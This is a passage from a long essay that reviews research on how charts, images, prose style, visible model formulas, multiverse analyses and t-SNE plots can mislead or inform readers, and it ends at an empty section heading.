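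If the axis starts at 20, the visible bars are 30 and 50 units long for April and 20 and 30 for May. The longer bar exceeds the shorter one by 67 percent in April and 50 percent in May, so April still appears to have grown faster. If the axis starts at 35, the bars are 15 and 35 for April and 5 and 15 for May. Now the excess is 133 percent in April and 200 percent in May, and the picture favours the wrong month. The switch comes at the starting value t where the two visible growth rates are equal:

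20 ÷ (50 − t) = 10 ÷ (40 − t), which gives t = 30

The difference between April's bars is twice the difference between May's wherever the axis starts. The experiment matched this reasoning. Truncation did not affect how well people judged differences between bars. They judged percentage growth about as well with a mildly truncated axis as with a full one, but truncating past the switching point very probably made them worse at it.

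A chart can also mislead without distorting the data. According to Medical Xpress (2022), a team that included the psychologist Jeremy Wilmer showed people a bar representing an average and asked them to draw the individual data points they thought were behind it. The drawings showed that many viewers had misunderstood the average itself, as well as the spread of the data, which the chart left out. Wilmer concluded that replacing many values with one bar can cause more confusion than it removes, even though it makes the chart look simpler.

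### Warnings, corrections and added context

In their review of earlier experiments, Long and Kay report that truncated bar charts still exaggerate differences after researchers have taught people about truncation.

Corrections work better, at least for a while. *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, by Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated axes. In the first round, people saw accurate and misleading charts and judged the size of the differences, according to Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022). All four corrections helped. Showing an accurate version of the same chart helped most, though its effect had weakened a week later.

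People can notice a chart's design choice without recognizing it as a fault. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, a 2026 study of young adults in vocational education, found that participants often mentioned a truncated axis without calling it misleading, and many took it as a given. After a correction, far more of them spotted it and said it was misleading, often with a feeling of triumph. None ever identified a 3D effect as misleading.

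Cherry-picking is harder to see than a truncated axis because the missing data leaves no mark on the chart. In *Visualization Guardrails*, Lisnic, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tried to expose it in interactive tools that let anyone plot, say, COVID deaths for a few chosen countries. Their guardrails are extra data that the tool adds automatically, such as faint lines for countries the user left out or the average of all countries.

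They first asked 130 people to use such a tool to make misleading charts. One guardrail, a miniature chart beside each menu item, made the task easier. Participants needed 21 clicks instead of 32 because they could see which items suited their story. Comparison lines on the main chart were more of an obstacle, but some people got around them by changing the story. One participant, who had to promote a policy that the lines showed to be poor, wrote that its peak came fast but fell just as fast.

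The researchers then showed the results to 160 other people. In one scenario, participants imagined travelling to an area with a dangerous virus and decided how much health insurance to buy, up to $100. They bought $45 on average after seeing a cherry-picked chart that played down the risk, and $63 if the chart also had comparison lines as guardrails. The other three scenarios gave no statistically significant results. When asked afterwards, 38 percent of participants hadn't noticed the guardrails, and another 23 percent had noticed but not understood them.

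A third experiment, with 675 people, removed the captions and controlled what the charts left out. Each person saw one chart of stock prices and said whether it supported the claim that a particular stock had the highest return. Comparison lines made people far more likely to reject the claim when the chart left out a better stock, but made no difference when nothing was missing. This is what a designer would want, since people became more sceptical only where they should.

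A line for the industry average worked less well. In the version with the most data missing, 13 of the 15 people who correctly rejected the claim mentioned the average in their reasons. Nine of the 31 people who accepted the claim also mentioned it, but they didn't work out that a stock below the average couldn't be the best.

More context can also make a page look more trustworthy than its claim deserves. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 487 online participants who saw charts whose captions oversold a country or stock. A caption might call a country's pandemic policy "one of the most effective" when the country had done slightly worse than average. Participants rated the chart's trustworthiness and guessed where the country or stock ranked, on a scale from 0 to 100.

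Comparison lines reduced the average error of the guesses by 5.3 points for countries and 3.25 for stocks. They also raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although the caption was as misleading as before. The added trust may be reasonable, because the question was about the chart, and a chart with more context deserves more trust. But lines chosen at random raised trust about as much as lines chosen to represent the data.

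The most worrying case was a set of comparison lines for similar countries, picked by a language model. In the COVID scenario, people trusted these lines more than a random selection, but those who saw them guessed the country's rank less accurately than people who saw no comparison lines. Nadib and colleagues explain that a country's neighbours can be very unlike the world as a whole. An author who chooses sensible-looking examples for an interactive gallery could unintentionally mislead readers in the same way.

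### Brain images and unnecessary graphs

In 2008, the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that pictures of brains make scientific arguments seem better. Their participants read short articles about brain research and rated the quality of the reasoning. In one invented article, the argument was that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain, which is not a valid inference. Across three experiments, articles with a brain image got higher ratings than articles with a bar graph, a different kind of brain map or no picture. The result became well known because it seemed to explain why people believe weak neuroscience.

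The persuasive effect of brain images has largely failed to replicate. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They combined their data with the original data and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect in four experiments but did find one in a fifth, where participants could compare a brain image directly with other pictures of the same kind of data. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that other researchers have also failed to reproduce the original result and that studies of jurors have given mixed results.

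The evidence that irrelevant words about the brain persuade readers has held up better than the evidence for pictures. Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without an irrelevant remark about the brain. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, both people without training in neuroscience and students in an introductory neuroscience class found the bad explanations more satisfying with the remark than without it. The experts Weisberg tested didn't, which suggests that expertise protects readers from this effect.

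*Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (BPS Research Digest, 2013) reports that Michael's team also reproduced the effect of the words. It suggests that the picture may have added nothing because the news story in the replications already contained persuasive language about the brain. If so, a decorative image might still matter on a page with plainer text, but the 2008 result isn't reliable evidence for that.

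Research on graphs followed a similar course. In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink had people read about a new drug for the common cold. Some also saw a simple graph that only repeated numbers from the text. About 97 percent of those who saw the graph believed the drug would work, compared with 68 percent of those who had only the text. Tal and Wansink concluded that even a trivial graph persuades people by making a claim look scientific.

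Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen thought the graph might simply have helped people understand the numbers. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017), they reported four replications with 623 people in total. Text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The graph seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only a little.

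These failures weaken the simplest version of the designers' warning, that a picture makes people believe whatever appears beside it. The evidence on truncated axes is unaffected, because those charts themselves misrepresent the size of a difference.

### Easy and difficult text

Distill's editors wanted articles that people could understand with less effort. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues studied a possible drawback, which they call the easiness effect, in *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017). They asked non-experts to read real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims after reading the popular articles, and felt more confident in their own judgement of those claims.

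This is a real concern for anyone who explains research to outsiders. But the study measured readers' agreement and confidence, not whether they could find a mistake, and agreeing with a true claim is not an error. Popular articles also tend to leave out methods and qualifications, so the extra confidence may have come partly from those omissions and not only from clearer prose.

In their 2008 paper *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz tested whether readers notice something false by asking them how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people know that it was Noah in the biblical story, but they tend to answer "two" anyway. When the font was easy to read, 88 percent missed the error, compared with 53 percent when it was hard to read. The hard font also made people less likely to answer correctly when a question contained no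 trick. Song and Schwarz concluded that difficult print makes people trust their first association less, whether or not it is right.

Later work has cast doubt on the broader idea that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully. A popular piece of evidence for it was a 2007 experiment in which 40 students solved more trick arithmetic problems when the print was hard to read. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 further studies and found no benefit across more than 7,000 people. This doesn't directly refute Song and Schwarz, because noticing Moses is a different task from solving arithmetic problems, but it makes their result a poor reason to write or print anything less legibly.

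Obscurity can also impress people. Kimmo Eriksson, in *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research described in two abstracts. One abstract included an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. On average, the equation raised people's ratings, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Like the irrelevant remarks about the brain, the equation mainly impressed people who couldn't easily judge the material, even though they were highly educated.

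Olah and Carter suggested in a footnote that some researchers write badly to hide weak work. David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock found some support for this in *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (2016). They compared 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data with 253 unretracted papers and 62 papers retracted for other reasons. The fraudulent papers were harder to read on average and contained more jargon.

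Markowitz and Hancock think the fraudulent authors were trying to make their papers harder to check. The study can't establish that motive, and it didn't test whether difficult prose delayed anyone who looked for the fraud. It also included only detected frauds. If clearly written frauds escape detection more often, the sample would overstate the link between fraud and obscure writing.

Even so, difficult writing is not a good defence against error. It may leave some readers less confident, but it also makes the claim harder to identify, and readers can't check a claim they haven't understood.

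### A visible formula and a missed mistake

One set of experiments comes closest to Victor's proposal that authors should let readers see the model behind a claim. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online workers to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a computer model. The model was a simple formula that added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

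Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also compared a formula with two inputs to one with eight, and made sure both gave the same rounded predictions on nearly all the apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how they presented the model.

The formula ignored the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it badly overpriced unusual apartments. The researchers invented one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. A sensible person would notice that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000 to the prediction and choose a lower price.

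In the first experiment, participants saw the apartment, guessed what the model would predict, learned its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the short formula were better at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the longer formula. On average, people would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

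People who saw a formula did worse on the apartment with three bathrooms, staying closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw no formula. The researchers then ran three variations of the experiment to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
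| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a message pointing out the odd mix of rooms | Worse without the message, no clear difference with it |

The harm was modest. Judging by the published test statistics, seeing the formula moved estimates towards the wrong price by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 to 0.4 in the second and fourth. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people's answers vary.) But the finding held up in two further experiments with new participants, so it is better replicated than most of the results on images and fonts.

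Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a single message about the rooms removed most of the disadvantage. People may also have been anchoring, which means staying close to a number they already had in mind. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula were good at predicting its inflated price, and then had that price in front of them when they made their own estimate. In the third experiment, they had their own earlier guess instead. But the harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation.

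Both remedies would be easy to use in an interactive article. Readers could predict the result before they see it, or be warned about cases that the model may handle badly. The researchers also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them. They hadn't tested this, and it might suit someone pricing an apartment better than it suits a reader who wants to criticize an argument.

The participants were laypeople with a practical task. Nobody had asked them to look for flaws in the formula, and they couldn't change its inputs to see what happened. The researchers, by contrast, knew how such formulas work and wanted a case that would make this one fail. They could see from the formula that it would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they invented the apartment with three bathrooms. They write that such a case would have been harder to find if they hadn't been able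 to see inside the model.

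## Letting readers redo the analysis: multiverse papers and pandemic dashboards

The formula for apartment prices had two inputs, and anyone who could see it had a chance of working out where it would fail. A research finding depends on many more decisions, such as which participants to exclude, what to do with extreme values and which statistical method to use, and readers see few of them. Other researchers with the same data could make different but equally sensible decisions and reach another conclusion. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call these possible analyses the garden of forking paths.

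Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed that researchers run every combination of reasonable analysis options, instead of just one, and report all the results. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) defines a reasonable option as one with firm theoretical and statistical support. Five decisions with four options each already produce 4⁵ = 1,024 analyses, according to the same paper.

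In *Increasing the Transparency of Research Papers with Explorable Multiverse Analyses*, Dragicevic, Jansen and colleagues (2019) borrowed from Victor's explorable explanations to make multiverse analyses interactive. When a reader switches a choice in the text, the figures, statistics and surrounding sentences change to match. The team put five examples on a companion website, *explorable multiverse analyses*. One reproduces part of the multiverse published by Steegen and colleagues. Another reanalyses an experiment on whether "power poses" make people take more risks, and lets readers set how plausible they found the effect before seeing the data.

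### One experiment, 56 analyses

The most basic example is *Re-Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations*, in which Dragicevic and Jansen reanalysed an experiment from a study they had published with a colleague five years earlier. The study tested whether 3D bar charts work better as physical objects than on a screen. In the experiment, the researchers timed sixteen people as they answered simple questions about country statistics using four versions of the chart.

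| Comparison | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical chart, with or without using fingers to mark places | Touch | Faster with touch |
| Physical chart without touch, or on-screen chart turned by rotating a real object | Visual realism | Faster with the physical chart |
| On-screen chart turned by rotating a real object, or with a mouse | Physical rotation | No evidence of a difference |

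The page opens with the original analysis. Readers can then switch between raw times and their logarithms, choose between two ways of calculating the confidence intervals, set the confidence level, and decide whether to correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. These choices give 56 combinations. Switching from logarithms to raw times turns the ratios between conditions into differences in seconds and changes the caption.

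The choice between raw times and logarithms can change which chart looks faster. In an invented example, four people take 10, 12, 14 and 100 seconds with one chart and 20, 22, 24 and 26 seconds with another. The averages are 34 and 23 seconds, so the first chart looks slower. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 20 and 23 seconds, so the first chart looks faster. The result reverses because taking logarithms greatly reduces the influence of the 100-second answer.

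In the real experiment, the findings about touch and realism largely held up across the 56 analyses. The results were less clear with raw times, probably because of a few abnormally slow answers. One method of calculating the intervals, the bootstrap, made the results look slightly stronger, but Dragicevic and Jansen warn that it tends to be overconfident with so few participants. A reader who knows some statistics can see from this that it might be worth challenging the use of logarithms, but not worth complaining that the authors picked a flattering interval, since the bootstrap would have made their results look stronger.

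The controls can't test every weakness in the study. All 56 analyses use the same sixteen people, so none could reveal a fault in how the researchers ran the experiment. Dragicevic and Jansen also left out the study's other experiment to keep the article simple, although they suspected that correcting for its seven comparisons would make some of its effects much less conclusive. They describe their choice of options as "highly personal and subjective". They disclosed these reservations themselves, after five years and a new analysis of old data. But since few readers use controls, many would see only the default figures and have to trust the authors' claim that the other analyses agree.

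### Official data, orthodox charts

Readers of an explorable paper can choose only from the options its authors supply. Many Americans had more freedom during the COVID-19 pandemic, because almost every state health department had a dashboard and many published data to download. People who thought the official response was excessive used the dashboards and data to make their own charts.

For *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected nearly 500,000 tweets about pandemic charts, containing over 41,000 images, and mapped who was sharing and replying to whom. The fourth-largest network had more than 2,500 users who were sceptical of pandemic measures. They used much the same kinds of charts as the other networks, mostly line, area and bar charts and maps, and many of their charts would have fitted in at a scientific conference. The researchers also followed five Facebook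 groups, each with between 10,000 and 300,000 followers, from March to September 2020.

Members of these groups did much of what Victor had hoped readers would do. They taught one another to download government data, often in live video tutorials, and helped newcomers find the original sources so they could repeat an analysis. One group banned material that members hadn't made themselves. Members argued about definitions and sampling, and said that testing mainly people with symptoms gave a misleading infection rate. According to Lee and colleagues, members trusted a scientific analysis only if they could replicate it themselves.

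Some of this scrutiny found real faults. A group of Texas mayors, council members and school board members discovered that a backlog of unaudited tests was distorting the state's testing figures, and the state then had a forensic data team investigate. In another case, a member rightly criticized a chart of deaths by county for not adjusting for population, which made small counties look better off than large ones even if they were doing just as badly. The chart's author rejected the correction, replying that "it is never biased to show data in its entirety, full scale".

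Even so, the groups concluded that the pandemic was exaggerated and no worse than flu, which public-health experts rejected. Lee and colleagues trace the difference partly to which data members accepted. Many dismissed case numbers because they rise with testing, and relied on deaths instead. Then they discounted many of the deaths too, arguing that people had died with the virus and not from it. Each objection has some merit, since more testing does find more cases. But the objections all favored the groups' view, and together they removed most of the evidence that could have counted against it.

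Lee and colleagues argue that more downloadable data, better charts or lessons in reading them won't be enough to produce agreement, and their evidence supports this well. It doesn't show that access to data made anyone more mistaken, because they didn't compare the members with similar people who lacked that access, or check how many of the charts were wrong. The members also deeply mistrusted health authorities and the press from the start. A reader of a machine-learning article is less likely to have a political stake in the answer, but may well have a favourite theory.

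### Twenty looks at noise

People who explore data without any such loyalty can still find patterns that aren't there. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. Anyone who tests pure noise once therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false hit, and a 95 percent chance of avoiding one. With several independent tests, the chance of avoiding false hits altogether is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each test:

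chance of at least one false hit in n tests = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 10 tests this is about 40 percent, and for 20 it is about 64 percent. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

Zgraggen's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, gives the example of a charity that sends new donors a different gift each year. About half of new donors usually give again. An employee looks through ten years of charts and sees nothing unusual except that more donors came back in the year the gift was a USB drive. Tested alone, that year gives a p-value of 0.028, so chance would produce a difference at least this large only 2.8 percent of the time. But the data were random numbers, and the employee had looked at ten years. The chance that at least one of ten years would look this striking is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 25 percent.

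*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested how often this happens to real people. The researchers generated artificial datasets about shoppers or sleepers, so they knew which relationships were real. They gave 28 students, all of whom had taken introductory statistics, up to 15 minutes with an interactive charting tool and asked them to write down any reliable observations. The students reported 155 "insights", and on average over 60 percent of each student's insights were false.

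The researchers then checked the same insights with statistical tests. The table lists overall accuracy separately from the share of claimed patterns that were false, because students sometimes reported that two things were unrelated, and they were usually right.

| How someone judged the insights | Average accuracy | Claimed patterns that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Students, by eye | 37.5% | 73.8% |
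| Tests on the same data | 92.4% | 11.0% |
| Tests on fresh data | 96.0% | 4.6% |
| Tests on the same data, counting unreported comparisons | 96.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the false patterns failed an ordinary statistical test on the same data in which the students had found them. So the students' biggest problem was that the charts didn't show whether a large difference was reliable. Testing still left an error rate of 11 percent, about twice the researchers' target, because it didn't account for comparisons the students had made but not reported. To count the comparisons, the team watched a recording of each session with the student, using eye-tracking to identify what the student had compared. The students had made 620 comparisons, about 22 each, but reported only five or six insights each. Including all the comparisons in the correction worked almost as well as collecting new data.

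The headline figure needs some caution because, as Zgraggen acknowledges, error rates depend on the tool, the users and the data. A dataset with 12 columns has 66 possible pairs of columns, and the researchers had planted real relationships in only six of them. A student who picked pairs at random would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) made two further criticisms. The students had no reason to hold back doubtful insights, since nobody penalized false ones, and their charts didn't show uncertainty. They also describe another study, in which people who used a commercial charting tool to answer specific questions were wrong at most 25 percent of the time.

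Sarma and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 online participants, who looked at 12, 16 or 20 small charts at once and tried to pick the sales regions that were profitable on average. They gained 50 points for each profitable region they picked and lost 150 for each unprofitable one. Some participants saw only the individual stores' profits as dots. Others saw the average with an interval, or a curve showing how uncertain the average was.

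With dots, participants made more false discoveries than a simple statistical rule that ignores the number of comparisons. With intervals or curves they made fewer, though still more than a rule that corrects for the number of comparisons. They didn't become stricter when more charts were on the screen. This suggests that a well-chosen display can make people more careful but won't make them adjust for how many comparisons they are making.

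### Choosing and searching

In a multiverse analysis, the author lists the options in advance, gives reasons for them and reports every result. If a finding appears in only 3 of 56 analyses, readers can see the other 53. Someone who searches until a pattern appears usually reports only the pattern. The students in Zgraggen's experiment left out their 620 other comparisons because they didn't think of them as results, not because they wanted to hide them.

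Readers can use the same controls to test a conclusion or to cherry-pick against it. A hostile reader of an explorable paper could try settings until the conclusion weakens, then post a screenshot of only that result. An author could also run all 56 analyses in private and publish only the best. If the data were pure noise and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent threshold would be about 94 percent. The real figure would be lower because analyses of the same data tend to agree, but it would still be above 5 percent. Before a reader can fairly criticize a paper based on one damaging setting, they need to check how many other settings agree with it and whether there is a good reason to prefer it.

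Researchers also have to justify which analyses belong in a multiverse. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason to expect them to agree on this more easily than on a single analysis. The options should be truly arbitrary and estimate the same quantity. Switching from COVID cases to COVID deaths fails that requirement because it changes the quantity from how far the virus has spread to how many people it has killed. The Facebook groups could learn from a multiverse with both measures that their conclusion depended on which one they used, but not which one should guide the decision to reopen a school.

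Hullman also warns against treating the share of analyses that agree as the probability that they are right. Suppose one method supports a claim and another doesn't. If the author adds two minor variants of the supportive method, three of the four analyses support the claim, although nobody has learned anything new about the data. *Multicurious* (2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, therefore asks researchers to check whether their options are both defensible and equivalent. Hullman still values multiverse analysis for prompting reflection and criticism, where even a disputed option can be informative.

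### All the branches at once

One answer to selective searching is to show every result together, as the *Boba* (2020) system does. Its demonstration follows a fictional researcher who tests whether a simplified page layout helps people with dyslexia read faster. She identifies six decisions, including how to define dyslexia and how accurate a participant must be to stay in the sample. The software turns them into 216 analyses, runs them all and displays the results next to a diagram of the decisions. She can then see how much the answer varies without clicking through the versions one by one.

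A complete display may be too large for a printed paper. In Nightingale, a data-visualization magazine, a researcher describes a multiverse of machine-learning models that their team had built. A peer reviewer asked for more detail on one part of it, and the team struggled to decide which part to show, so they built an interactive version that let readers choose. The team added controls in response to a reader's question, which is a better sign than adding them for decoration.

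These tools depend on somebody listing the decisions, and authors may not notice every decision they make. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a way to recover decisions from the analysis code and compare them with the reasons in the written report. Hullman writes that a reader can already ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to replicate a paper's analyses, and that generating a multiverse is only a small step further. That would let sceptics test papers whose authors offered no interactive controls, but it would also make it very easy to search for a version of the analysis that fails.

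Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested how people respond to such analyses. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts, and gave each of them two questions. One was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and the other was about which groups of capuchin monkeys win fights. The researchers picked these because defensible analyses of the same data gave answers ranging from positive to negative. For one question, participants saw a single analysis by an AI agent. For the other, they saw three or nine side by side, with the choices behind each. They gave their best estimate before and after, and the researchers measured how far it had moved:

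weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

A person who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 7 gives that result a weight of 0.7. Participants relied less on extreme results when they saw several analyses, and finished closer to the middle of the full range. They rarely thought of a specific choice the agent could have made differently unless they saw the alternatives. Nine analyses gave little benefit over three, and participants reported slightly more useful mental effort with three.

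This is fairly direct evidence that showing alternatives helps people who wouldn't look for them. But the comparison favoured showing alternatives, because the single analysis always gave the lowest or highest of the nine results, and a typical result would have misled people less. The participants who were shown alternatives also saw them together, whereas readers of the 2019 papers have to switch between them. Someone who reads one of those papers at its default settings is more like the participants who saw a single analysis.

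## The 2016 t-SNE article: interactive figures that show how a plot misleads

Readers of a scientific scatter plot usually see one version of it, even when the program that drew it could have produced many. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced one such program, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), in 2008. Like the methods in the guide that arranged the Metropolitan Museum's artworks, it performs dimensionality reduction. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) used interactive figures to warn Distill's readers about misreading these plots. Because its whole purpose was to expose a misleading graphic, the article is a favourable case for the advocates of interactive writing.

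### How t-SNE places the points

Suppose a biologist has measured the activity of 2,000 genes in each of 10,000 cells. Each cell is a point in a space with 2,000 dimensions, which is impossible to draw. t-SNE places every cell on a flat page and is designed to keep cells that are close together in the original space close together on the page.

It begins by turning distances into probabilities. For each point i, every other point j gets a share of i's "neighbourliness", and the shares add up to 1:

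p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all points other than i

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the two points in the full data, and σᵢ controls how quickly the share shrinks with distance. The program then combines the two directions into one number for each pair, where n is the number of points:

p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) ÷ 2n

It calculates a similar number from the distance e(i,j) between the points on the page, using a curve with a longer tail, which leaves more room between points that are only moderately close:

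q(i,j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e(i,j)²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all pairs

Finally, it moves the points around in small steps to make the q values match the p values. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all pairs of p(i,j) × log(p(i,j) ÷ q(i,j))

This measure is asymmetric. If a pair has a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.001 on the page, it adds 0.023 to the sum. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the pair's own term is −0.0023, and the sum rises only because less probability is left for the other pairs. Separating neighbours therefore increases the sum much more than misplacing two distant groups.

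The user chooses a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have. The program adjusts σᵢ separately for every point until the shares have that perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(sum over j of p(j|i) × log₂ p(j|i))

Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3. If σ is 1, their shares are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is about 1.7, because the nearest point gets the largest share by far. If σ is 2, the shares are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity rises to 2.8.

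### Six demonstrations

The Distill article applies t-SNE to small invented datasets, using a version that runs in the reader's browser. The original points appear beside t-SNE plots of them at perplexities from 2 to 100. Unless otherwise noted, t-SNE ran for 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 10, which scales the size of each step.

The simplest dataset has two well-separated clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton had written that the method was fairly robust to changes in perplexity and that typical values were between 5 and 50. Both clusters appear in that range, although their shapes vary a lot. At perplexity 100 they merge. If the program is stopped too early, after 10 to 120 steps, the clusters can look like lines or even single points.

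The article next shows two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. In the t-SNE plots, they look about the same size. This happens because distances in the looser cluster are about ten times as long, so t-SNE makes σᵢ about ten times as large to reach the same perplexity. The factors of ten cancel in the formula for p(j|i), leaving the same probabilities as in the tight cluster.

The third demonstration has three clusters of 50 points, with one gap between clusters five times as wide as another. At low perplexities the clusters look equally far apart. Perplexity 50 shows the gaps well, but when Wattenberg and colleagues increased each cluster to 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. The formulas again suggest a reason. In a cluster of 50, each point has only 49 others around it, so a perplexity of 50 forces σᵢ to widen until points in other clusters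 get some weight. In a cluster of 200, each point has 50 neighbours within its own cluster, so the plot loses the information about where the other clusters are.

The fourth dataset is noise, 500 points drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the plot has dramatic clumps that mean nothing. The even spread at perplexity 30 reflects a real property of the data, though it looks suspicious. Random points in 100 dimensions nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, as if on the surface of a sphere, and an ordinary flat projection would hide that.

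The last two demonstrations are about shape. Two parallel lines of points stay recognizable at suitable perplexities but curve slightly outwards. When a tight group sits inside a loose one, perplexity 30 shows the arrangement correctly but makes the inner group much too large, and at 50 the outer group turns into a ring. On a knotted loop at perplexity 2, two of five t-SNE runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave essentially the same picture.

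Readers can learn from adjusting these figures because they know the right answer. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" uses synthetic data, so anyone can compare the plot with the data's true structure and see where the plot is wrong. Victor's filter figure had the same advantage. The noise example also serves as a baseline, because its plot shows clumps even though the data has no clusters. If the same clumps appeared in a plot of a laboratory's unpublished data, someone might well take them for a discovery.

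A biologist plotting data from real cells doesn't know the true groupings, so they can't check the plot against them. They can try several perplexities, as the article recommends, or run t-SNE on invented data of a similar size. But they can't use the article's figures to determine which clumps in their own plot are real.

### Which lessons depend on the settings

The documentation for smallvis, a package for the R programming language, includes an independent replication of the three-cluster demonstration. Its developer, Melville, used almost the same settings but replaced the random starting positions with a fixed start based on principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which they vary most. Most of the same distortions appeared. Melville then tried higher perplexities on the clusters of 200 points and got a good plot at 200. The article was right that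 none of its trial values worked, but those values stopped at 100, so readers could not see that a higher one did. Melville still agreed with the article's main point that getting the overall layout right takes fine-tuning.

Kobak and Linderman found in 2021 that the starting positions strongly affect how faithful the finished plot is, and recommended starting from PCA, according to *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026). Kobak and Berens had earlier recommended a high learning rate and combining similarities over a range of scales. One rule of thumb for large datasets is to set the learning rate to the number of points divided by 12, or about 8,300 for 100,000 cells. The article's rate of 10 suits its tiny examples, but someone who used it on a dataset that size would probably stop long before the plot had settled.

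| Demonstration | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Pinched or pointlike clusters | Stopping early; the number of steps needed varies with the data and learning rate |
| Clusters of unequal spread look equal | Built into t-SNE, because σᵢ adapts to each point |
| Gaps between clusters disappear | Perplexity relative to cluster size, and partly the starting positions |
| Clumps in random noise | A perplexity of 2, below the usual range |
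| Parallel lines curve outwards | Mostly built in, for the same reason as the cluster sizes |
| A knot breaks differently in each run | Random starting positions combined with a perplexity of 2 |

If every run started from the same point, all five plots of the knot would look alike. The plot would be reproducible, but it could still show a break that isn't in the data.

Few people choose the perplexity of 2 used in the noise example, but good settings are still hard to pick. Two Six Technologies, presenting a prototype that chooses them automatically, notes that a combination that suits one dataset may not suit another. Earlier theorists had proved that, under certain conditions, clustered data give a clustered t-SNE plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2026) proved that a plot with clear clusters can also come from data without them, and that readers can't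 always tell from a plot how extreme an outlier is. The article's warning about false clusters therefore applies beyond one unusual setting.

The article lists one correction, dated 18 October 2016, five days after publication. Van der Maaten had pointed out a problem when the perplexity is larger than the number of points. In a dataset of 100 points, each has only 99 possible neighbours, so no value of σᵢ can produce a perplexity of 100. The authors corrected the article and turned the problem into a warning about the merged clusters. They thanked him at the foot of the page but didn't record whether he had noticed it in a figure, the text or the code. He co-invented the method, so he was not a typical reader.

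The later qualifications to the article's claims all came from people who ran their own programs. Melville needed a perplexity outside the article's range, and Kobak and Linderman published their experiments on starting positions more than four years after the article. The article's page still includes an invitation to report mistakes on GitHub, but neither finding appears among its corrections.

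### Elephants and single cells

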